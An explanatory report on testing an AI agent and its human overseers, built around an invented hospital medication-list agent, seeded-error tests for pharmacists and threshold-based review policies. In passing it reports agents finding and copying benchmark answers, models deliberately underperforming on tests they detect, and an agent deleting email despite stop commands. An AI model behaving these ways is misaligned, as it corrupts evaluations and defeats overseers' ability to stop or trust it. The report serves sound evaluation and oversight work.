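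The specification requires the agent to consult three records. To check this, the hospital should look in the record system's own log for three successful reads of the right patient's files, rather than rely on the agent's statement that it "reviewed the ward chart". Most of these checks can run automatically on all 600 cases, while pharmacists read a sample of the full records to look for problems that the checks don't cover.

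### Counting severe failures

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare disaster, and treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint. But their safety score can also hide rare, severe failures. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation on one task in 100 therefore scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, even though one severe failure per 100 lists would be ten times the limit in the hospital.

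The hospital needs the actual number of severe failures and must also allow for those the test could have missed by chance. If each list has a probability p of a severe failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent lists is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one severe failure.

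| Cases with no severe failure | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If an agent fails none of its test cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on its failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this shortcut to show that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

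Working alone, the invented agent gets 531 of the 600 held-out lists right (88.5%) and has no severe failures. The lower confidence bound on its reliability is about 86%, and chance cannot plausibly explain the shortfall from 95%. The hospital could still meet its requirement if pharmacists corrected enough of the 69 wrong lists before they reached the pharmacy, but this test did not measure whether they would.

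The agent had no severe failures in 600 lists, which is encouraging but inconclusive. Its true rate could plausibly be as high as five per 1,000 lists, while the hospital requires fewer than one. An agent with a rate of two per 1,000, twice the limit, would still have about a 30% chance of completing 600 lists without a severe failure (0.998⁶⁰⁰).

To lower the bound to 0.1%, the hospital would need 2,995 lists with no severe failure, and pharmacists would have to establish the correct version of each one. One severe failure would raise the number to about 4,740. *CORE-RL* (2026) notes that the number of cases needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, because it takes a lot of evidence to tell an agent just below the limit from one just above it.

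The hospital can learn more from each case by choosing cases that a dangerous agent would probably fail and a safe one would probably pass. In an illustration by Kaur where harm is rare, one clean trial on a test that catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. For example, the hospital could write cases in which the ward stopped a blood thinner but an old prescription still lists it. Such cases can expose a dangerous agent in few trials, but they don't show how often an ordinary list would go badly wrong, which is the rate the limit applies to.

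### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Running the same lists again is a poor way to reach 2,995, because 150 cases run 20 times each give 3,000 results from only 150 patients. If a severe failure depends on something in the patient's records, such as a drug that the agent confuses with another, the repeats add little information about patients who are not in the test. If no run had a severe failure, the upper bound on the share of patients affected would be 2.0%, based on 150 cases. A bound of 0.1% would be justified only if every run carried the same risk, regardless of the patient.

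Testers can estimate how much repeated runs of the same tasks add to the precision of an average score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet model, 78% of the variation in scores came from differences between tasks and the rest from differences between runs of the same task. The standard correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per task and ρ is the share of variation between tasks. Five runs of each of 87 tasks, 435 in total, therefore give about as much information as 106 single runs on different tasks (435 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.78)).

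Lists from different patients can also be too similar, because those from the same ward may reflect the same doctor's habits. The hospital would therefore learn less from 600 discharges on two wards than from 600 across all its wards. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) handles this by separating three sources of uncertainty: repeated attempts, individual tasks and broader scenarios. In the hospital, these could be runs, patients and wards.

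AI developers' own reports can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined cases in which developers reported zero or almost no successes at a dangerous task. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks and made 30 attempts at each. Google made between 5 and 30 attempts per task. None of these numbers can go directly into the formula for independent cases. If a report gives only "0%", a reader cannot tell whether the true count was zero or a small number rounded down.

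The formula also assumes that the hospital chose the number of cases in advance. If the hospital kept testing until the results looked good enough, the formula would understate the uncertainty. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes bounds for kinds of failure that have not yet appeared, which stay valid whenever the tester stops. Testers can make a simple estimate of the chance that the next case will produce a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If 1,000 cases produced six kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimate would be 0.6%. This estimate assumes that testers classify failures consistently, and it does not measure how harmful a new kind would be.

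### When the test itself misleads

A good score doesn't show that an agent can do the task if the agent could look up the answers. The Princeton researchers found, while checking their GAIA tests, that the agent could open a folder containing the correct answers. It could also find copies of the benchmark online, and in many cases it went directly to one. In a conference talk, Kirgis (2025) described a model that found the benchmark's page through a web search and took the answer from it.

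The hospital has a similar problem, because the correct list for a past patient may already be in the record system. A pharmacist may have corrected it on the day, or a family doctor may have copied it into a later letter. The test therefore has to run on a copy of the records that contains nothing written after the agent would have started. Testers should also check which files the agent opened, in case they failed to remove a later entry.

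Faulty marking can distort results too, as the errors in τ-bench did. Princeton University researchers, who run the *HAL* leaderboard, declared another benchmark, CORE-Bench, solved after they ran Claude Opus 4.5 with different agent software and corrected some marking errors by hand. Anyone who relied on the earlier score would have underestimated the model.

Using a language model as the marker saves time, but it is not accurate enough for rare failures. In the study by Gritta and colleagues, the automated marker agreed with people on about 94–99% of the checklist questions, which is good enough to compare how well agents follow a procedure. But a marker that misjudged 2% of lists would get 12 of the hospital's 600 wrong, and the limit is fewer than one severe failure in 1,000. Pharmacists should therefore review every list that the marker fails and a random sample of those it passes. They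 should also personally check every list for high-risk drugs, because if the marker missed a severe failure, the record would wrongly show none.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Conversely, an agent could take more care in a test than it would in ordinary work. Running more test cases would not solve this, because if a model follows one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all of its results depend on that inference.

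Small clues can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. The file paths in Princeton's GAIA tests contained the benchmark's name until the researchers removed it. The hospital should use realistic patient names, dates and ward codes, and search the agent's working records for remarks about being tested. It could also have the agent prepare lists for current patients alongside the normal service, with software intercepting each list before it reaches the pharmacy. If the agent made clearly more errors on these lists than on the 600 held-out cases, the hospital would have to find out why before relying on the 88.5%.

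## Testing the people who oversee the agent

The invented agent got 69 of 600 lists wrong when working alone, so the hospital depends on its pharmacists to find the bad lists before they go out. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can leave people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. Having a pharmacist on the rota is therefore not evidence of oversight, and the hospital has to test its pharmacists as carefully as it tested the agent.

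### Noticing, understanding, intervening and taking over

An overseer has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, act before it does harm, and sometimes finish the job without the agent. People can fail at any of these steps. Summer Yue saw that her agent was deleting her email and knew it had to be stopped, but her stop commands had no effect.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced where oversight fails. They asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects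 with a recorded outcome (39%).

Participants did more checking than the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, which means that few of the failures came from doing nothing. Often, though, they only reran an example or asked the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They fixed the defect in 26 of these, misread the evidence in five, and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four. They fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code.

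A hospital that recorded only the final result would not know which of these problems its pharmacists had. It should measure each part of the work separately:

| Part of the work | Measure |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Detection rate: wrong lists flagged ÷ wrong lists reviewed. False alarm rate: correct lists flagged ÷ correct lists reviewed |
| Understanding | Share of flagged wrong lists for which the pharmacist identifies the wrong entry and what it should be |
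| Intervening | Time from the list's arrival to its correction, and the share of errors corrected before the list would have gone out |
| Taking over | Share of lists that are correct when a pharmacist finishes them without the agent, and the time this takes |

The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a pharmacist who flagged every list would catch every error. False alarms also take time, and a pharmacist who changes a correct list creates an error.

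*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats locating and defining an error as a separate skill, on the premise that people must find unwanted behaviour before they can react to it well. At the hospital, a pharmacist would show this skill by writing "the ward stopped this tablet on Tuesday" rather than just "check this".

The median time to intervene can be short even when some interventions come too late. If a pharmacist corrects nine lists in five minutes each and the tenth after a day, the median is five minutes, but one patient has gone home with the wrong list. To test whether a pharmacist can take over from the agent, the hospital can stop the agent halfway through a list, have the pharmacist finish it from the records, and have a colleague mark the result.

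Published figures are a poor substitute for these measurements. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and much of the other work is conceptual.

### Seeded errors and the airport precedent

A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester places in the pharmacists' work, so the tester can count how many they catch and how many they miss. If the hospital counted only the errors its pharmacists caught, it would not know how many they had missed.

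Airports have an established version of this test, called threat image projection. Software adds a pre-recorded picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. When a screener spots the threat, the software immediately reveals that it was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that airports use this to show screeners threats more often, to give them feedback they almost never get from real work, and to measure their performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

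The hospital could adapt the method as follows:

1. A pharmacist from outside the reviewing team collects errors that the agent made on the 600 test lists. She adds some severe errors that it has not made, such as leaving a stopped blood thinner on the list.
2. She puts each error into an otherwise correct list. A colleague confirms that it really is an error and that a reviewer could find it from the records.
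3. The software places the altered lists in the ordinary queue, with nothing to distinguish them. It blocks them from leaving the hospital, whatever the reviewer decides.
4. The reviewers work at their usual pace while the software records each decision, its time and any corrections.
5. After each decision on an altered list, the software reveals the seeded error and restores the original, which the reviewer then checks as usual.
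6. The tester counts the catches and misses, and has another pharmacist check a sample of the ordinary lists to find false alarms.

The block in the third step needs its own test before the trial begins. If it failed, a deliberate mistake could reach a patient.

An overseer's score depends heavily on which errors the test includes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another, a difference the researchers had not seen in their pilot. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find, and allowing for each image's difficulty. The hospital should likewise draw most of its seeded errors at random from the agent's real mistakes, and report omissions separately from wrong entries. A missing medicine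 is probably harder to notice than a wrong entry, because nothing on the list looks odd.

### Why people miss rare errors

People search less thoroughly for things they seldom find. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments that compared searches where about 2% of images contained a target with searches where about 50% did. When targets were rare, people found a smaller share of them. They also raised fewer false alarms, decided faster that nothing was there, and looked at fewer objects in each image. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports an experiment with simulated security cameras in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours.

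A test in which half the lists were wrong would therefore overstate how well the pharmacists catch errors. The hypothetical agent gets 11.5% of lists wrong, so about one in nine lists in a random selection would contain an error. Seeding errors into 4% of the lists would raise that share only modestly, to about 15.5%.

The distortion is larger for severe errors. The test of the agent suggests that the agent makes at most about five severe errors per 1,000 lists. If the hospital seeded ten more per 1,000, reviewers would see at least three times as many as they normally do, and would probably catch a larger share of them than usual. Airports reduce this problem by projecting threats all the time, so that screeners always work under test conditions. A hospital that seeds errors for a month and then stops should expect its detection rate to fall.

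Seeding errors less often makes the test more realistic but slower. To place 40 errors, the hospital needs 1,000 reviewed lists if it seeds 4% of them and 4,000 if it seeds 1%.

The hospital should tell the pharmacists that it plants errors and how it will use the results, but not when or where the errors will appear. If it kept the programme secret, the pharmacists would probably stop trusting it once someone found out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting errors, but warns that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may later use the data to judge staff for other purposes.

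Telling people about the test makes them more alert for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, in which they had fixed 28% of the silent defects. In the next three, they fixed 51%. One participant said that seeing the results had made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but a team that expects a test this week is likely to do better than it would in an ordinary week. Spreading the seeds over several weeks gives a fairer result.

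The spacing of seeded errors matters too. In the same experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Still, if the software reveals a missed error and the next seeded list arrives five minutes later, the result on that list will be a poor measure of the pharmacist's usual attention.

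### What 34 catches out of 40 show

In the invented hospital, the pharmacists catch 34 of 40 seeded errors, or 85%. With so few errors, luck could account for a good part of that result. The lower confidence bound is the detection rate p at which the chance of catching 34 or more would be only 5%:

Σ C(40, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 34 to 40

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of 40. The solution is p ≈ 0.725, so the test supports a detection rate of at least 72.5% at 95% confidence. If the pharmacists had caught 170 of 200 errors, which is also 85%, the lower bound would be about 80%.

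The formula treats the 40 errors as independent and equally hard to catch. If one tired pharmacist made five of the six misses, or if all six involved an omitted medicine, the hospital would have a specific problem that the average doesn't show. There are only six misses, so the hospital should review each one.

Forty seeded errors are far too few to rank the pharmacists against one another. If each pharmacist saw five, one who catches 85% of errors in the long run would catch all five only 44% of the time, and one who catches 60% would do so 8% of the time. This is why the study of individual airport screeners recommends pooling results until there are enough for a statistical analysis.

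The 85% also applies only to lists that a pharmacist reviews, so it is not the reliability of the agent and pharmacists together. That reliability depends on how many bad lists reach a reviewer.

### Over-reliance and workload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong. Confidence gives little protection against it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who failed to fix a silent defect rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Seeing their earlier mistakes did not noticeably improve how well people's confidence matched their results. A hospital therefore can't find its weak reviewers by asking the pharmacists how sure they are.

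Knowledge of the work seems to help more than familiarity with AI. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

General questionnaires about AI skill are no better for choosing overseers. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI knowledge with their test scores. The correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All three studies came from one research programme, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Among the tests reviewed, Verí also found no validated one that covered all the skills needed to supervise an agent that uses tools,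 such as limiting its permissions, recovering from its mistakes and checking its claim to have finished.

Supervising an agent can also be harder work than it feels. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) used EEG (scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity) to compare programmers using a coding agent with programmers using AI that does not act by itself. Cognitive load was higher with the agent, whether or not people were working on their own projects. The gap was widest when they explained what they wanted and when they monitored the result. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help made reading code more work at every level of experience, because people had to both understand the code and compare it with the AI's account. That study concerns an assistant rather than an agent, but a pharmacist who checks a finished list against three records has a similar double task.

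Long sessions add to the problem. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study of working screeners that used threat image projection. When the workload was high, the screeners' detection rate had fallen by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. Pharmacists may not show the same decline, because they review medication lists rather than X-ray images and can pause between them. The hospital should check this by comparing its pharmacists' detection of seeds in the first and last hours of a shift.

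These experiments tested programmers and screeners, not pharmacists. The programmers had little at stake, and one participant in *Looks Fine to Me* admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. Pharmacists may check more carefully when a patient could come to harm, which is a reason to measure how well they check at work rather than assume they do better.

### The case that agents wear down their overseers

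Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue more broadly that current agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to pursue a goal, approve actions, check accuracy and foresee consequences, all while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. After enough approval requests, people stop reading what they approve. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it and lose touch with the details of each case, which leaves them poorly prepared for a rare and serious error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

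Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that would make matters worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries over work that encourages users to check it.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas people overseeing an agent must authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that an explanation can be wrong and can lead readers to settle on an opinion too early, and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session.

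A more radical objection is that agents will become so well aligned with human wishes that nobody will need to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences may reward the agreeable style that makes overseers less vigilant. Their reply is convincing for a hospital that must decide now about an agent that gets one list in nine wrong.

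The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, but only parts of it are well supported. Experiments provide good evidence that people over-rely on agents and find supervising them demanding, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but this is little evidence of whether a pharmacist would forget how to spot a wrong dose. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues thought their programming was getting "rusty", but that is an impression, and the experiment was too short to measure any decline. Frequent users of agents did no worse in the experiment than other participants. This counts slightly against the idea that using agents soon makes people worse overseers, although a study of 36 people is too small to rule it out.

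A hospital can check for skill loss without settling the dispute. Before the launch, it can mark some lists that each pharmacist prepares without the agent, then repeat the exercise every few months. If the results get worse, the pharmacists are losing skill. The exercise gives them some practice too. The hospital can also watch for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, one of the warning signs that Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Faster reviews could mean the pharmacists have stopped paying attention or have become more efficient, and the share of seeded errors they catch would help distinguish the two.

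### Checklists, performance tests and the EU AI Act

An organisation can assess its overseers much more cheaply with a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives example items: the overseer knows that people tend to over-trust AI, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. At the other extreme, an assessor can have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they detect its errors, step in when necessary and override it correctly.

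Checklists are quick and easy to compare, but two pharmacists can tick the same training box even if one catches nearly every error and the other catches half. Performance tests measure how well people oversee the agent, but they take time and need people who know how to design experiments, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues also point out that some goals, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. They suggest combining the methods, for example by running a performance test when a checklist gives an unclear result.

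For a high-stakes task, that arrangement relies too much on the checklist. A checklist works well for finding what is plainly missing, since no experiment is needed to show that a hospital without a working stop control isn't ready. But a clean checklist should never replace the performance test. Medication lists have a correct answer, so the fairness problem does not arise, and seeding errors in them keeps the cost down because pharmacists take the test during their ordinary work.

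The law may eventually require evidence of this kind. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a "high-risk" system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies a minimum detection rate, so a company could try to comply with paperwork alone.

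Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone both until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under certain EU safety laws. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) names medical devices among those products, so the later date would apply to the hospital if its agent counted as a high-risk medical device. A system in service before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design does not change.

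The same amendment weakened a more general duty to educate staff about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. They must still ensure that the people who oversee high-risk systems are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. A certificate from a general AI course would be weak evidence of that competence.

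### Human readiness levels and operator licences

Engineers have a scale for how well a system suits the people who will use it. The nine human readiness levels, published as a US standard in 2021, complement the better-known technology readiness levels, which rate how mature a technology is. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, describe them in three groups:

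| Levels | What the developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Studied the users' abilities and limits, and turned them into requirements |
| 4–6 | Tested parts of the design, then prototypes, then a mature design in a realistic simulation or the real setting |
| 7–9 | Verified the full system with representative users in its working environment, approved it in real operations, then used it successfully while monitoring how people perform with it |

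Yalim and Handley propose that an AI system pass both a technical and a social test before it moves up a level. In their example, the developers of a model that ranks maintenance jobs must, at level 4, train it to a set standard and try out parts of the work with maintenance staff. This would prevent a team from perfecting a model before thinking about its users.

However, the levels rate a design, not the people on duty. A system could reach level 8 with representative users and then go to a hospital where no pharmacist had seen it. Browne and Bailey come closer to what a readiness report needs by making human readiness one of five requirements that a military AI system must meet separately, so excellent data or software cannot make up for untrained users. The assessor has to find out whether users know the system's limits and whether procedures specify when a person must step in.

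Licensing rules for pilots and nuclear reactor operators go further by testing named individuals. In the United States, a reactor operator's licence covers a particular plant. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, which includes emergencies on a simulator. Licensed operators take regular retests and must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the licence active. Pilots similarly need a separate rating for each type of large aircraft, and may not carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days.

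A hospital could borrow several of these ideas without creating a formal licence. Each pharmacist would qualify on the configuration in use, rehearse rare failures that may never come up in a seeded-error trial, and lose the qualification after too long away from the work. Pharmacists might also need retraining when the agent is updated. The requirement for recent practice matters especially because the agent takes over the routine work that used to provide it, so a pharmacist could review lists all year without writing one.

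An examination also has a weakness, because pharmacists know they are taking it. It shows what they can do when alert and prepared, so the hospital still needs seeded errors to measure what they do during ordinary work.

### Shifts, staffing and the authority to stop

A team of good pharmacists can still perform poorly if it is too small. If a careful review takes ten minutes, one pharmacist can complete at most 48 in an eight-hour shift without a break. When more lists arrive than that, either patients wait or the reviews get shorter. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of the difference is the time the repair took, but a hospital that allows half the time a proper review needs should still expect more missed errors.

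The trial should therefore include nights, weekends and the busiest discharge day, with the staff who normally work then. A team average can hide poor results on one shift. If most of the six misses in the invented trial came from Sunday nights, the hospital could add a pharmacist on Sundays or switch the agent off until Monday. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between work with and without the agent. They would also remove targets that reward people for approving more work, and bar anyone from giving an approval they benefit from.

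Some failures are visible only across several reviewers' work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the overseer who corrects one output from the people who look for trends across many. If the agent starts halving the dose of one heart drug, five pharmacists might each correct one list without realizing that the error is repeated, while the same mistake goes out on all the lists that nobody reviews. The hospital can test for this by putting the same error in lists for several reviewers and recording how long it takes someone to notice the pattern. If nobody does, it should assign a named person to read each day's corrections.

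Somebody on every shift also has to be able to stop the agent. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have the control to carry it out. Article 26 likewise lists both competence and authority. For example, if only the chief pharmacist may halt the agent, nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop it while the chief pharmacist is asleep.

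A drill can test this part of the arrangement. On a shift that the staff do not know in advance, the tester gives the most junior pharmacist on duty a batch of lists that meets the hospital's written conditions for a halt. The pharmacist should use the real stop control, from wherever they normally work. The tester then records how long the agent takes to stop, how many lists it would have sent in the meantime, and whether the remaining staff can prepare the waiting lists by hand.

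## Measuring the agent and its overseers together

The invented agent gets 88.5% of lists right on its own, and the pharmacists catch 85% of seeded errors in the lists they review. The number of correct lists that reach pharmacies also depends on the hospital's oversight policy, the rule that decides which lists a person reviews, so the hospital has to test the agent, the pharmacists and the policy together.

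### How the success rates combine

Suppose the agent gives each finished list a confidence figure, and the hospital sends every list below a certain threshold to a pharmacist. Let c be the share of lists that go out without review, and a the share of those that are correct. The rest, 1 − c, go to a pharmacist, and h is the share of reviewed lists that are correct afterwards. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

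R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

In the hospital's joint test (also invented), the threshold releases 420 of the 600 held-out lists, of which 9 are wrong. It sends 180 to pharmacists, of which 60 are wrong. The pharmacists correct 51 of these and miss 9. So c is 0.70, a is 411 ÷ 420 = 97.9%, and h is 171 ÷ 180 = 95%:

R = 0.70 × 0.979 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.970

In other words, 582 of the 600 lists are correct when they reach the pharmacy.

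The detection rate differs from h. The pharmacists caught 85% of the wrong lists they saw, but h is 95% because 120 of the 180 lists were already right. If the pharmacists had also introduced errors into some of the right lists, h would be lower but the detection rate would be the same.

R depends heavily on how well the threshold selects lists for review. If the pharmacists had reviewed 180 lists chosen at random, they would have seen only about 21 of the 69 wrong lists, and R would have been about 91.4%. Reviewing all 600 lists would raise R to about 98.3% if they still caught 85% of the errors, but at ten minutes a list, the extra 420 reviews would take 70 hours.

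### Choosing a threshold and testing it

Chatrath and colleagues, who work at the company Scale AI, built a testing procedure around this formula. They call it READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. When people review finished work, it goes as follows:

1. Run the agent without help on representative cases. Record its confidence, its cost and whether it succeeded on each one.
2. Divide the cases at random into a development set and a held-out set.
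3. Use the development set to calculate R and the cost of review for every possible threshold. The agent finishes each case before the threshold applies, so the same saved runs serve for all of them.
4. Discard every threshold whose R falls short of the target plus a safety margin, and choose the cheapest of the rest. If every review costs the same, this is the one that sends the fewest cases to people.
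5. Freeze that threshold and apply it to the held-out set. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on R reaches the target.

An organisation that fails the last step needs new held-out cases before it tries another threshold. The hospital has to choose its threshold on a separate set of past discharges before it uses the 600.

With 582 correct lists out of 600, the hospital's lower bound is about 95.6%, so the arrangement qualifies at 95%. It would not qualify at 97%, even though exactly 97% of the lists were correct. If 22 wrong lists had got through instead of 18, it would not have qualified at 95% either, although 96.3% would have been correct. Because pharmacists actually reviewed the 180 lists, the bound allows for chance in their results as well as in the agent's.

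This result covers only the first of the hospital's two requirements. R counts a harmless duplicate and a fatal dose as one failure each. READY allows a separate limit on severe failures, but 600 lists are too few to show that their rate is below one per 1,000. A threshold based on confidence also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do, so the hospital may want a pharmacist to see every list that includes a blood thinner, however confident the agent is.

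*Act or Escalate?* (2026) instead sets a threshold by comparing costs. If the agent has a probability p of being right, releasing its work unreviewed costs an average of (1 − p) × the cost of an error. Review is worthwhile when this exceeds the cost of a review, which happens when p is below 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error). If a wrong list costs 40 times as much as a review, the hospital should review every list with less than a 97.5% chance of being right. The calculation leaves out reviewers' mistakes, and it requires accurate probabilities and a price for an injury. A reliability target doesn't require that price, but someone still has to decide how many wrong lists are acceptable.

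### Sixteen systems on a clinical audit

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on the clinical audits described earlier, such as the one about kidney injury after a scan. They tested 16 systems, each a model with its agent software, on 750 cases, half for development and half held out. The target was 76%, the safety margin was five percentage points, and they assumed people would get 90% of reviewed cases right.

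Four of the systems show what the procedure adds to an accuracy score:

| System | Accuracy alone, development cases | Share sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified at 76%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

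GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601). Across the 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

The direction of the gap between the two is more certain than its size, which depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If people got every reviewed case right, GPT-5.4 would need review on 27.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 25.6%. If they got 80% right, the figures would be 68.8% and 41.6%. Results at a single target also depend on which thresholds are available. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and ranked its answers better, yet it needed review on 61.9% of cases against 33.9%, because its nearest usable threshold gave far more reliability than the target required.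 Gemini 3.1 Pro was an extreme case. It stated only five different confidence levels, and on the development cases no threshold short of reviewing everything reached 81%, the target plus the margin.

GLM-5.2 was among the three most accurate systems and sent the fewest cases to people. Its reliability on the held-out cases was just above the target, but the lower bound on that reliability was well below the target. To qualify, it would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, which would have raised its review rate to 32.0%.

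The margin matters because the threshold that just meets the target on the development cases with the least review often does so partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for 31 targets, which gave 496 combinations of system and target. Without a margin, only 46% of the chosen policies qualified on the held-out cases. The five-point margin raised this to 95% but required more review.

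They also tried a rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person, whatever the agent's confidence. They expected this to waste reviewers' time, but the rule needed slightly less review on average (48.9% of cases against 53.0%), because those verdicts were wrong more often. This somewhat supports using both the type of case and the agent's confidence to decide which cases people review.

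No system in the study had confidence figures as informative as the invented agent's. The hospital's split into two piles gives a ranking score of 0.82 by itself, while the best system in the study scored 0.711. If the 180 reviewed lists had included only 40 of the 69 wrong ones, and the pharmacists had again missed 15% of those, 35 wrong lists would have reached pharmacies and the hospital would have failed its own test with a score of 94.2%.

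### The weak points of the study

These results depend heavily on the assumption that people get 90% of reviewed cases right, and no clinicians reviewed the cases to test it. Because the unreviewed work was always less than 90% correct, R could not exceed 90%, and no system could have met a 95% target like the hospital's. Even at a target of 85%, the procedure sent more than 90% of every system's cases to people. With the assumed accuracy lowered to 80% and the target at 76%, it sent every case to a person for nine of the 16 systems.

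*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the benchmark the cases come from, provides some evidence on whether 90% is realistic. Three AI models produced the answer key, and clinicians checked a sample of it. The clinicians agreed with the key in all 46 cases where the models had been unanimous, but in only 18 of 24 (75%) where the models had split two to one. On 25 cases that two clinicians judged separately, they agreed with each other 80% of the time. At most one clinician can be right when two disagree, so their average accuracy on the 25 cases could not have exceeded 90%, even if they were right every time they agreed.

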